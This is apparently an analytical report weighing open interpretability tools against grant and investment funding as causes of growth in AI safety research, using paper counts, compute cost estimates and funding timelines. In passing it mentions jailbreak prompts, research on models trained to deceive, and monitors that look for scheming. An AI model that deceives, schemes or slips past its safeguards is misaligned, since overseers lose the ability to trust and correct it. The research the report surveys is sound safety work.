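Cheaper access widened research in all three cases, but none of the studies measured how evenly effort was spread across a whole field. A tool can open new questions within a topic while drawing people away from other topics. If interpretability's share in the Tracker rose from 28% to 40% and the other topics shrank in proportion, the Herfindahl index would rise from 0.164 to 0.219, even if the interpretability papers had become far more varied.

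Some tools, such as a cell line or a cheap sensor, can serve many kinds of experiment. Software built around one method might instead narrow a topic, because it makes that method easier relative to its alternatives. An analyst should therefore calculate concentration both across the field and within the topic.

### What money can move

Myers studied calls in which the NIH sets money aside for research on a chosen subject. Scientists could instead apply through the NIH's open competitions. Myers formed 20.2 million scientist-call pairs and used text-matching software to compare each call with the scientist's earlier publications. On average, a scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of entering a given call.

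Similarity mattered much more than money. In a version of the model that allowed for expected competition, a funding call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's earlier work raised the chance of entry by 17.5 in 10,000. An equivalent increase in the money on offer raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th.

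Expected funding had to quadruple to make up for a project being one standard deviation further from a scientist's past work. In an early abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers put the extra cost at $1 million a year and called the change of direction "qualitatively small". He illustrates a change of about this size with a scientist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys and then works on a vaccine for a monkey relative of HIV instead of testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys.

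In his dissertation, *Three Essays On The Costs Of Inducing Innovation* (2018), Myers found that the NIH could generate research in specific areas by directing its resources there. Moving researchers between topics is expensive, however, so grants for established researchers should mainly attract those from neighbouring topics. A rush of entrants from distant fields would therefore be better evidence for a tool than for funding.

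That inference is weaker for alignment research. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas many interpretability experiments need only an open model and rented computers, so switching topics may be cheaper. A student choosing a first topic also has little earlier work to abandon. Grants that pay for students could therefore shift a field more easily than Myers's results for established scientists suggest, and the newcomers would look much like those a free tool attracts.

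Myers did not measure whether funding made biomedical research more or less concentrated. NIH staff said they designed the funding calls to fill "portfolio gaps", so the calls were often meant to spread effort out. A funder that does this directs money to topics scientists avoid, and a simple comparison with popular topics would understate what the money achieved. Political pressure may have had the opposite effect, because lobbying for research on a disease tends to increase with both the harm the disease causes and the scientific opportunities.

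### Three obstacles to separating the causes

#### Tools follow interest

Developers often build tools for topics that already have many potential users, so the growth is at least part of the reason those tools exist. A graph of papers published after the release then makes growth that was already under way look like an effect of the tool. Grants can also follow interest, since a popular topic produces more applications.

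Checking for an earlier trend reveals the simplest version of this problem, but misses cases where a developer correctly predicts a boom and releases the tool just before it. Accidental timing gives more convincing evidence, so Furman and Stern used collections that moved because of budgets and a job change. In software, a company might open its internal code after a reorganisation, or a tool might support one model before another only because of a licensing delay.

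#### Funders pay for tools

Myers describes an NIH call for new technologies to study the human microbiome, the micro-organisms in and on the body. If a grant from such a call produces a cheap method and many unfunded scientists adopt it, the surge depends on both the money and the tool. By the definitions used here, this surge is tooling-driven because the later researchers entered when experiments became cheaper. A record of who paid for the tool is still useful to a funder deciding what to support next.

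This kind of spending can have a large effect for its size. Furman and Stern assumed that adding a material to a resource centre cost $10,000. On that assumption, each extra citation cost between a third and less than a tenth of the roughly $2,900 per citation for funding new research. A small tool grant could therefore start a large surge while barely changing a topic's funding total, and an analyst who compared topics only by funding would probably overlook it.

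#### A famous result can bring both

A striking paper may persuade developers to build tools, funders to announce grants and students to change topics, all within a few months. Suppose the paper appears in January, followed by a tool in April, grants in June and a rise in publications in September. An event study dated to April or June would show growth after the event and little sign of a trend before it, even if the tool and the grants had no effect.

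The comparison has to be between people equally exposed to the result. Everyone working on the topic could have read the paper, but the tool helped only with some models and only some applicants received grants. If growth is limited to those models or applicants, it is hard to attribute to the paper alone.

Funding rules sometimes accidentally create a fair comparison. At the NIH, committees organized by type of science score proposals, but the proposals then compete for money within a disease area. Two similar proposals can therefore have different chances of funding for reasons unrelated to the promise of their topics. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) used these differences to isolate the effect of funding on industry, and found that an extra $10 million led to a net increase of 2.3 private-sector patents.

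### The data that would separate them

Telling the two apart requires a dataset with one row for each paper, listing the models and software it used, the grants behind it, and whether each author was new to the topic. Published code often shows which tools a project used and when its first files appeared, which is a better guide to when the project started than the publication date. Acknowledgements list grant numbers, but authors may leave out general support such as a salary or free computing time.

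With those details, an analyst can divide the papers into four groups:

| | Work that the tool supports | Work that the tool does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Authors with new grants | Tool and funding could both matter | Growth points to funding |
| Authors without new grants | Growth points to the tool | Growth points to another cause, such as a famous result |

The two groups exposed to only one cause are the most informative. If every grant holder used the tool and nobody else did, those groups would be empty and no statistical method could separate the effects. The table also needs counts from before the release and the awards, because the groups may already have been growing at different rates.

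The best evidence on the effect of funding is the scores of rejected applications, which funders hold. Applicants who narrowly missed a grant had access to the same free tools and papers as those who narrowly won one. If the winners go on to publish much more on the topic, funding probably explains the difference, provided the others did not find money elsewhere. For tools, monthly download counts would show whether use rose before the number of papers did, though automated downloads can inflate the counts. Data on what each project spent on computing and staff time would also help, but researchers rarely report it.

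## How much of the growth do open tools explain?

Open tools let researchers study sparse autoencoders with far fewer resources, and probably caused a good part of the growth of that research. They explain less of the growth in interpretability as a whole. On arXiv, interpretability did not outgrow the rest of safety research until 2025, about three years after TransformerLens, the oldest of the main tools, came out.

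### What each tool made cheaper

To study a language model's activations, a researcher needs code to intercept them, and different models often need different code. TransformerLens, a free software library, provides this code. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* runs a small model on some text and saves all of its internal activations with one line of code. The library puts many models into a common format, so a researcher can repeat an experiment on another model by changing the model's name in the code. StefanHex, a member of MATS's Winter 2022 cohort, used the library in a tutorial meant to get readers doing practical mechanistic interpretability in one weekend.

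Later tools removed other steps.

| Date | Tool | Step it made cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | TransformerLens | Saving and changing a model's activations |
| Early 2024 | Neuronpedia's research platform | Looking up what a feature responds to, and steering with it |
| 2024 | SAELens | Training sparse autoencoders and loading ready-trained ones |
| 2024 | Steering libraries such as repeng | Building a steering vector from contrasting prompts and applying it |
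| 2024 | nnsight | Intercepting activations in a model's original code, including on a remote computer when the model is too large for the user's own |
| July 2024 | Gemma Scope | Obtaining trained sparse autoencoders for every layer of two open models |
| June 2025 | Circuit Tracer on Neuronpedia | Mapping how features influence one another on the way to an answer |
| September 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | Doing the same kinds of analysis on five newer models |
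| April 2026 | InterpKit | Steering a model with one typed command |

The dates are for a first release, a launch announcement or a technical paper, so they are only accurate enough for comparisons by year.

Neuronpedia is a website that stores features and the text that activates them. Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it began in summer 2023 as a reference for the neurons of one small model. For a while it was a game in which players explained neurons, and in early 2024 it turned to serving researchers. By then, sparse autoencoders had created a new need, because each one produces thousands of features that someone has to store, search and display. Neuronpedia warned that such engineering problems could slow or prevent research. By March 2025 the site had data on more than 60 million features, neurons and similar units from 11 models.

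Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024 to speed up other people's research. It contains more than 400 sparse autoencoders, which researchers can download instead of training their own.

### The cost of one experiment

Suppose a student wants to find out whether sparse autoencoder features can detect harmful requests at a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. Without a ready-made sparse autoencoder, the student has to train one. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, report that one with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. They trained this size on 8 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The training therefore takes

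(8 × 10⁹ / 4,096) × 0.045 seconds × 8 chips ≈ 195 chip-hours.

The student also has to run the language model on all that text to collect the activations. By a common rule of thumb, running a network takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training one takes about six. This sparse autoencoder has just under a billion parameters, and the text has to pass through only half of the language model to reach a middle layer. Collecting the activations would therefore take about 1.5 times as much computing as training the autoencoder, bringing the total to nearly 500 chip-hours, or about $1,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The activations would also fill about 110 terabytes of disk space unless the student generated them during training.

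With Gemma Scope, the student can start with the experiment. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 8,910 prompts to study this question. If we assume 200 tokens per prompt, the experiment processes 1.8 million tokens instead of 8 billion and takes about five chip-minutes. Even if the student's code were only a tenth as efficient as DeepMind's, the experiment would take less than one chip-hour.

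A ready-made sparse autoencoder cuts the computing several thousandfold, but few students would have done that much computing without it. Many would have studied a smaller model or trained a smaller sparse autoencoder instead. Training one with 16,000 features on half as much text takes only about 12 chip-hours, although collecting activations from the same language model would still take about 150.

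Some researchers could have paid to train their own sparse autoencoders. According to *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, every MATS fellow gets $12,000 of computing, enough to train several at the assumed price. Gemma Scope therefore matters most to people without such a budget and to anyone who needs sparse autoencoders for every layer. Training the complete Gemma Scope set took more than 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which is more than almost any university group could afford.

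None of these figures includes the researcher's time. In 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box* still attributed the limited interest in mechanistic interpretability to the expertise and effort it requires. Even with a free sparse autoencoder, researchers have to choose a good question and check whether a feature means what its label suggests.

### Releases beside paper counts

If open tools drove interpretability's growth, interpretability should have grown faster than other safety research soon after the tools came out. The next table gives year-over-year growth, calculated from the arXiv counts in *A genealogy of AI safety*.

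| Year | Interpretability preprints | Safety preprints |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 2023 | 1.5-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 2024 | 2.1-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 2025 | 2.6-fold | 1.7-fold |

TransformerLens was available throughout 2023, but interpretability grew more slowly than safety research in both 2023 and 2024. Over the four years, interpretability preprints grew 9.5-fold and safety preprints 10.9-fold. The early tools may have kept interpretability from falling further behind, but these counts give no evidence that they made it grow faster than safety research.

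Growth in 2025, the first full year after the release of SAELens and Gemma Scope, fits the open-tools explanation better. If interpretability preprints had grown only as fast as safety research that year, they would have risen from 257 to 447, but they reached 657. The extra 210 papers are a little over half of the year's growth. Open tools are one of several possible reasons for them, along with wider use of the search terms.

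By a rough calculation, the tools for sparse autoencoders can explain at most about two-thirds of the extra 210 papers. Sparse coding had 44 of the 202 interpretability entries in Arb Research's review of 2025. If the 657 preprints had the same mix, about 143 were on sparse autoencoders. The two-thirds figure assumes that none of those 143 would have existed without the tools.

Growth in research also leads people to build open tools. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write in *Gemma Scope 2* that they trained the new set in response to "a surge of recent work" using sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia likewise turned to sparse autoencoders when researchers were already excited about them.

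### Traces of use

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, is the best available record of who uses ready-made sparse autoencoders. At least 64 of the studies (46%) used an existing sparse autoencoder or compared several, and their main contribution was not a new design. If the same share holds for the estimated 143 preprints, about 66 of them fall into this group, which is a sixth of interpretability's growth in 2025. The number could be higher because 46% is a minimum.

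The number of papers that exist because of ready-made sparse autoencoders is probably lower than the number that use them. A team that downloaded Gemma Scope might otherwise have trained a smaller sparse autoencoder, used one of the many others that Neuronpedia hosts, or answered the same question with a different method.

The evidence is clearer that open tools affect how researchers design experiments. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark that tests ways of making a model answer in a chosen language. It could include sparse autoencoders only at layers where someone had already trained one, while simpler methods could use any layer.

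Gemma Scope's uneven coverage would allow a stronger test. It has sparse autoencoders for every layer of the base version of Gemma 2 9B, but for only three layers of the instruction-tuned version. An analyst could check which layers papers on the instruction-tuned version study. If papers using sparse autoencoders cluster at those three layers much more than papers using other methods do, the availability of sparse autoencoders is affecting which layers researchers study.

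Much of the data needed to answer this question already exists. Lamsiyah and colleagues publish a register of their 138 studies with fields for the model, layer and sparse autoencoder, so someone could calculate the share that rely on Gemma Scope. Nobody seems to have published that share, or a yearly count of papers citing each tool. Download counts for the libraries and models are public, but no study seems to compare them with the number of papers.

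Free tools should also bring in outsiders, who have become much more common in safety research. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. But those figures combine all topics, and they would support the tool explanation only if outsiders had entered interpretability faster than they entered topics without comparable tools.

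### After Google DeepMind cut back

The closest thing to a natural experiment came on 26 March 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In an earlier progress update, the team had named its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

The decision followed the test on harmful requests. Smith and colleagues trained classifiers on one set of prompts and tested them on unfamiliar ones, including new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activations, was almost perfect on both sets. A classifier using a single sparse autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 features fitted them well but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training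 the sparse autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Other negative results appeared around the same time. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders at tasks where they had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers recall that early gains repeatedly misled them, then disappeared once they built a strong enough comparison. They used Gemma Scope for much of this work, so the free tool also made the method's weaknesses easier to find. Papers reporting those weaknesses still count as growth in the topic when growth is measured by number of papers.

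What other researchers did next is evidence about what caused the surge. If they had entered because they expected sparse autoencoders to work, many should have left. If they had jobs or grants in interpretability, they should have stayed in the topic but changed methods. If they had come because the experiments took few resources, many should have carried on, since the sparse autoencoders were still free to use.

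| Year | Studies in the survey | Of these, mainly about designing sparse autoencoders | LessWrong posts tagged "sparse autoencoders" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| 2024 | 18 | 5 | 100 |
| 2025 | 53 | 12 | 41 |
| 2026 | 66 (to 12 October) | 10 | 9 (to 24 April) |

Forum posts fell, but papers apparently did not. The survey lists 4.4 studies a month for 2025 and about 7 a month for 2026. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that these totals are not a growth curve. They searched mainly for work from 2024 onwards, and they date each study by the version they cite, so a 2024 preprint that a conference published in 2025 counts as 2025. But publication delays are unlikely to explain the list's preprints from August and September 2026, which appeared almost a year and a half after DeepMind's announcement.

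The forum and the papers may differ because different people write for each. People on LessWrong were close to the DeepMind team and its arguments, and some had probably begun to lose interest before the announcement. Academic authors may have given less weight to one company's results or not known about them.

The mix of papers also changed. Smith and colleagues had advised researchers to spend much less effort on small improvements to how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations. Studies mainly about sparse autoencoder design fell from 23% of the survey's total in 2025 to 15% in 2026. Studies of speech, images and other non-text data rose from 1 to 11, the largest increase of any category. Gemma Scope covers only text models, so it cannot have supplied the sparse autoencoders for work on speech. That part of the growth is more likely due to the method's fame or easier coding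 than to pretrained sparse autoencoders.

DeepMind's researchers switched methods. They planned to compare models before and after further training, study models trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length. DeepMind still employed them to do interpretability, so their behaviour fits the prediction for people with jobs in the topic. They also trained and released Gemma Scope 2, which gave other researchers better access to free sparse autoencoders after the switch.

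Researchers also disagreed about what the results meant. Anthropic's Sam Marks argued in the comments on DeepMind's post that a linear probe used only as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability, because nobody examines what it has found. On that view, a task where probes win is evidence that interpretability isn't needed, and researchers persuaded by it should leave the topic rather than change tools. Instead, the number of mechanistic interpretability papers at the main conferences nearly quadrupled in 2025, although many of those authors had started work before the announcement.

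Papers on sparse autoencoders kept appearing after some leading users had lost confidence in the method. This is moderate evidence that people kept working on it because the work was easy to do, although some continued because they disagreed with DeepMind. It is weaker evidence about why they started.

### Steering was cheap from the start

Steering has never required a large up-front investment that open tools could reduce. A researcher needs only an open model, some contrasting prompts and a few lines of code. Lieberum and colleagues contrast steering vectors with sparse autoencoders, which they call "highly expensive and difficult to train", and McDougall and colleagues made the same comparison a year later.

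For example, a project might build a vector from 100 pairs of 50-token prompts and then test it on 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each. That is 210,000 tokens, about 1/38,000 of the text used to train the sparse autoencoder in the earlier example. InterpKit reduces the coding to one command. Its demonstration gives GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the prompt "My favorite animal is the", pushes the model's activations away from "earth" and towards "aquatic", and prints the normal and steered endings side by side.

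Steering takes fewer resources than sparse autoencoders but has attracted less work, so low resource needs alone don't make a method popular. Arb Research's review of 2025 lists 15 entries under activation engineering and 44 under sparse coding. Performance doesn't explain the gap either. In the language benchmark, steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the version based on sparse autoencoders scored 42.3. The two used different layers, which may explain part of the difference in scores, but steering with average activations was clearly competitive.

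The most likely explanation is that researchers expected more from sparse autoencoders than from steering. Steering changes a behaviour that the researcher has already chosen, while a sparse autoencoder might reveal something nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues say the best justification for the field's large investment was the hope that the method would transform interpretability. Free tools can help researchers turn that hope into many papers, but they don't explain why researchers had it.

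The comparison probably misses many steering papers that are listed under other topics. At the 2025 Workshop on Actionable Interpretability, more poster titles mentioned steering than sparse autoencoders. The comparison also lacks a yearly count of steering papers to compare with the tool releases.

Such a count could help test whether steering research grew because experiments were easy to run. If so, papers should have followed the release of good open models more closely than the release of libraries. A competent programmer can write steering code in a few hours at most, so the libraries should have made little difference, but a researcher who cannot download a model cannot steer it at all.

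### What else changed at the same time

Other safety topics also became easier to study. Much red-teaming requires only access to a chatbot and some ideas for attacking it, and it is one of the largest topics in the AI Safety Research Tracker. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which researchers can also study without access to a model's internals, went from almost nothing to 55 papers. Comparing interpretability with the rest of safety research removes the effect of anything that made all topics equally easier to study. But if red-teaming became easier even faster than interpretability did, the comparison also understates how much interpretability tools contributed to growth.

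The spread of language models is a second alternative explanation for the growth. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, papers with a language-model keyword rose from 944 in 2023 to 3,720 in 2025, a 3.9-fold increase, while mechanistic interpretability papers rose from 13 to 100. If mechanistic interpretability papers had grown at the same rate as language-model papers, there would have been about 51 in 2025. The growing number of people working on language models could therefore account for nearly half of the increase, leaving about 49 papers to be explained by tools, funding, influential results and changes in vocabulary.

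Influential papers are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out because they came out in the same months as the tools. Sparse autoencoders build on decades of earlier research, but Barez and colleagues date the use of these autoencoders on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024. Neuronpedia became a research platform a few months before that, and Gemma Scope came out shortly after. A researcher who started in autumn 2024 could have been inspired by the papers, enabled by the tools, or both.

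Comparing models can avoid this problem, because free sparse autoencoders existed for only some of them. GPT-2 Small, for instance, had a set covering all its layers. An analyst could pair each such model with a similarly popular one that had none, then compare how many interpretability papers used each model before and after the autoencoders' release.

### Coding agents lower the cost of everything

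Since late 2025, AI agents that write and run code have cut the labour in almost every kind of computational research. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) write in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that building interpretability tools or starting research is now "often a matter of a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". One of their examples is Zach Goldfine, who was still learning the subject through a course when he built a framework that lets a coding agent replicate published interpretability papers. He used it to produce a draft replication, on six open models, of an Anthropic study. They also describe an experiment in which Chanin had Claude improve sparse autoencoders on its own, scoring them against 16,000 artificial features.

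An agent can write the training code for a sparse autoencoder in minutes, but the training still takes the same 195 chip-hours unless the agent finds a more efficient method. Ready-trained sparse autoencoders make that training unnecessary, but the researcher still has to write the experiment. Using both therefore saves the most, and agents alone should help most with work that mainly required labour, such as steering a small model.

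This makes the growth in 2026 hard to attribute to interpretability tools. Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop more than doubled between August 2025 and May 2026, just as capable agents became available. Gemma Scope 2 was released in the same period, but it would have had to take effect extraordinarily fast to produce most of that rise. The workshop did grow faster than its host conference, perhaps because interpretability experiments on small open models are unusually easy to automate.

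Comparing interpretability with other work that needs only code and a small model, such as research on how small networks learn during training, would help separate the effect of agents from that of specialised tools. If that research grew as fast as interpretability after late 2025, agents are probably the main cause. If interpretability grew faster, its specialised tools may also have contributed.

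Download counts will also become a worse guide to research. An agent can write its own code to intercept activations, so a library could lose users while the topic grows. An agent could also install the same library again for every run, which would greatly increase downloads even if no new researchers joined the field.

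## How much of the growth does funding explain?

Philanthropic grants directly explain only a small part of the growth in safety papers, because most of the added papers have no visible link to a safety funder or organisation. Investors and grantmakers committed much more money to interpretability from 2025, but most of it arrived after the number of papers had started to rise. Universities and companies also fund this research through salaries, but nobody seems to have broken that spending down by topic.

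### Funders and employers named in the papers

The AI Safety Research Tracker team searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programs and funders. They checked the first page and the start of the acknowledgments, and a language model judged whether each match was an author's employer, a credit or a passing mention. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that about 600 papers had a confirmed link to a name on the list.

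The number of linked papers rose from 5 in 2019 to 150 in 2026, while the number of papers searched rose from 9 to 954. Linked papers therefore account for 145 of the 945 extra papers, or 15%. The 2019 counts are tiny, but the share of papers with a link was also lower in 2026 (16%) than across 2019 to 2025 (roughly a third).

Philanthropic funders are credited in a minority of the linked papers. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is credited in 120 papers, about 5% of those searched. The Long-Term Future Fund is credited in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. By comparison, Google DeepMind staff are authors on 107 papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51.

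These figures are strong evidence that philanthropy was not the main direct cause of the overall growth. Linked papers could account for half of the increase only if the search had missed more than two-thirds of the linked papers in 2026. The Tracker estimates that the search missed about 10% of affiliations, but gives no error rate for funders.

Philanthropy may have had a larger indirect effect. A student who learns about alignment through a grant-funded course and then joins an ordinary university lab might never mention a safety funder in a paper.

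#### What the search leaves out

The counts are a lower bound on funding of all kinds because the list covers only safety organisations and funders. A professor paid by a university, with students on national science grants, would usually have no link to the list. Such researchers probably make up a large part of the field. ETO, using a broad definition of safety, found that Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most safety articles, with Tsinghua University fifth.

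General support, such as a university salary, explains how a professor could afford to study interpretability, but not why they chose it. If the university would have paid the same salary for work on computer vision, the salary did not cause a surge in interpretability research. A national grant specifically for interpretability could have, but the Tracker's search would miss both kinds of funding.

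Company grants to outside researchers are another gap. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) examined the funders of about 49,800 AI papers and found that research funded by large technology companies was becoming less common at top conferences, although its influence on citations grew. Growth in this funding is therefore unlikely to explain the growth in AI papers as a whole, but the study doesn't separate safety research from other AI research.

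#### No published split by topic

The Tracker's post doesn't show how many credits belong to interpretability papers. The underlying data is public, so an analyst could match each paper's topic with its funders and compare interpretability with other topics year by year.

Even if all 120 papers crediting Open Philanthropy were about interpretability, they would be only 18% of the 657 papers on that topic. If they had the same mix of topics as other safety papers, about 34 would be on interpretability, or 5% of the papers on that topic. Both percentages would be higher if the search missed many acknowledgments.

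### The recorded grants

*A genealogy of AI safety* lists 79 grants worth $763.6 million and assigns most of the money to topics, including $1.04 million to interpretability and $96.7 million to evaluations. The author calculates each topic's expected number of papers by multiplying its funding by the field's average number of papers per dollar, then compares this with the topic's actual number of arXiv papers. Interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as expected from its recorded grants.

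The recorded grants can't have covered the whole cost of the research. They total $1.04 million, or about $1,600 for each of the Tracker's 657 interpretability papers, which is less than a month's pay for most researchers.

Other grant records suggest that the $1.04 million total misses a lot of funding. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* records a recommendation of $737,000 for a single group. In an earlier alignment program, Open Philanthropy recommended $15.7 million and named five recipients under interpretability. If those five received more than 7% of the money, they received more than the $1.04 million recorded for the whole topic.

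*Genealogy* also records some interpretability funding under other topics. It treats Redwood Research, a nonprofit, as an AI control organisation, and records $32 million in grants to it from 2021 to 2023. But Redwood's researchers also did interpretability work in those years, including a well-known 2022 study of how GPT-2 chooses the right name to complete a sentence. The largest category, field-building, has $326.1 million and includes fellowships that train people in many topics. If 1% of that money supported interpretability, that would be about $3.3 million, three times the amount recorded for interpretability.

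The evaluations total, by contrast, overstates spending to date because it includes some budgets announced for several years. Most of the total comes from government institutes, and Canada's alone accounts for $36.5 million, from a five-year budget. The 93-fold difference between the two topics is therefore unreliable.

A topic can grow through funding without appearing to grow at conferences. Evaluations received nearly all of their recorded funding in 2024 and 2025, yet the Tracker lists only 55 papers on evaluating dangerous capabilities. Much of the money probably pays people to test new models and write reports for governments.

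### Award dates and paper growth

If grants and investment started the surge in interpretability, they should have come early enough before it for people to do the research. The next table lists some of the largest recent commitments, along with funding for rival topics.

| Date | Funding | Amount | Place of interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Goodfire, first investment round | $7 million | The company's whole business |
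| April 2025 | Goodfire, second round | $50 million | The company's whole business |
| April 2025 (deadline) | Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety proposals | About $40 million planned | 7 of 21 research areas concern model transparency |
| December 2025 | AI Safety Fund, 11 grants | Over $5 million | Not among the four subjects |
| February 2026 | UK Alignment Project, first awards | £27 million | Eligible, but no published total |
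| February 2026 | Goodfire, third round | $150 million | The company's whole business |
| May 2026 (deadline) | Schmidt Sciences' interpretability call | $300,000 to $1 million per project | The whole call |

Interpretability preprints had already doubled in 2024 and grew 2.6-fold in 2025. Only Goodfire's first round came early enough to pay for a full year of work by the end of 2025.

According to *Genealogy*, Open Philanthropy's annual spending on technical safety peaked at $81.7 million in 2021 and was about $28 million in 2024. Over the same period, the number of safety preprints on arXiv rose about sixfold. This is only weak evidence that funding didn't cause the growth, because a grant made in 2021 could support a student for several years. The spending figures also come from different counting methods, and Open Philanthropy puts its own 2024 total at about $50 million.

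#### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* describes the 21 research areas that the planned $40 million was for. Seven of them came under model transparency, including ways to find features, monitor activations and compare interpretability methods. The funder marked eight of the 21 areas as favourites, including only one of the seven transparency areas but four of the five in adversarial machine learning.

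Within transparency, the call favoured applying methods that examine a model's internals, including steering, to realistic tasks. For work on finding features, it asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, which it described as the most widely studied approach. It therefore encouraged interpretability but tried to spread effort within the topic, so its funding would be a poor explanation for a rise in sparse autoencoder papers after the call.

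Applications closed on 15 April 2025. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months of receiving each application, and projects would typically last six months to two years. Grants for computing could have produced results sooner, but most of the new projects could not have contributed much to the 657 interpretability preprints of 2025.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's jump from 320 submissions in August 2025 to 801 in May 2026 fits the timing better, but there were probably too few grants to explain it. If a third of the $40 million went to transparency projects, and each received £450,000 (the average award in the UK's Alignment Project, or about $560,000), the money would have funded about 24 projects. Each would have needed to produce about 20 workshop submissions to explain the whole increase. Smaller grants would have reached more people, so the list of awards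 would be more useful than the total. Sorting those awards by topic would also show whether a third is a reasonable guess.

#### The Alignment Project and its rivals

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, then expanded it to £27 million with help from companies and other governments. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that the fund covers alignment, control and interpretability. The institute chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

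The announcement links to a full list of projects but gives no count by topic. It mentions mathematics, economics and cognitive science, and none of its three detailed examples is mainly about interpretability. Each topic's share of the fund's research agenda would not be a good substitute for a count, since UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* warns that some topics have longer descriptions simply because the institute and its collaborators have worked on them more.

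The first awards came too late to explain the growth up to early 2026. By then, conferences had already accepted the 2025 papers in *Whose Safety?* and received the submissions for ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026. Some applicants may have changed topics while preparing proposals, but applications closed only in September 2025, according to My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*.

The project could allow the comparison between winners and near-misses described earlier, because 41 of the 101 proposals its reviewers shortlisted did not receive an award. The teams behind those 41 may have to wait for another chance, since UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar program is unlikely in 2026.

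Some recent safety funding went to topics that compete with interpretability. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes the latest 11 grants from the AI Safety Fund, which an industry group runs. They cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and evaluations of AI agents. One recipient, Apollo Research, is building monitors that look for scheming without examining a model's internals. Growth in interpretability after these grants would therefore be hard to attribute to a general rise in safety funding.

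Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, issued a call in 2026 solely for interpretability research. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* describes a pilot program to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models, with projects lasting one to three years. Proposals were due on 26 May, more than two weeks after submissions to the workshop closed.

#### Investment in Goodfire

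Goodfire sells tools that help developers understand and edit AI models. It raised $7 million in August 2024 (Deng, 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*), $50 million in April 2025 (Longterm Wiki, *Goodfire*), and then $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (Venture Capital Access Online, 2026, *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation*).

The three rounds total $207 million, about 200 times the interpretability grants in *Genealogy*. *Genealogy* keeps investments separate from grants because investors expect a return, but for measuring crowding, it doesn't matter which of the two pays a researcher's salary. Adding the $268.5 million of venture investment that *Genealogy* records, including Goodfire's $50 million, would nearly eliminate the 37-fold gap that makes the topic look underfunded.

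Goodfire's own staff can explain only a small part of the surge. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 29 people at the company. If each had led one preprint in 2025, their papers would have made up 7% of the 400-paper increase in interpretability preprints. Most of the company's money also goes towards its business rather than academic publishing.

The hope of a job at a start-up or large company could have influenced many more people. A student might study interpretability without a grant because these companies now hire for it. Expected salaries would then contribute to the growth, but the resulting papers would not need to credit an investor. Asking newcomers when they chose the topic and which jobs they had in mind would give some evidence of this effect.

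### Company research as funding by salary

When a company assigns a researcher to interpretability, it funds the topic without announcing a grant. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) give the most useful breakdown of company research in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to one approach.

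| Approach | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | 3% |
| Deliberately misaligned models for study | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
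| AI control | 0 | 0% |

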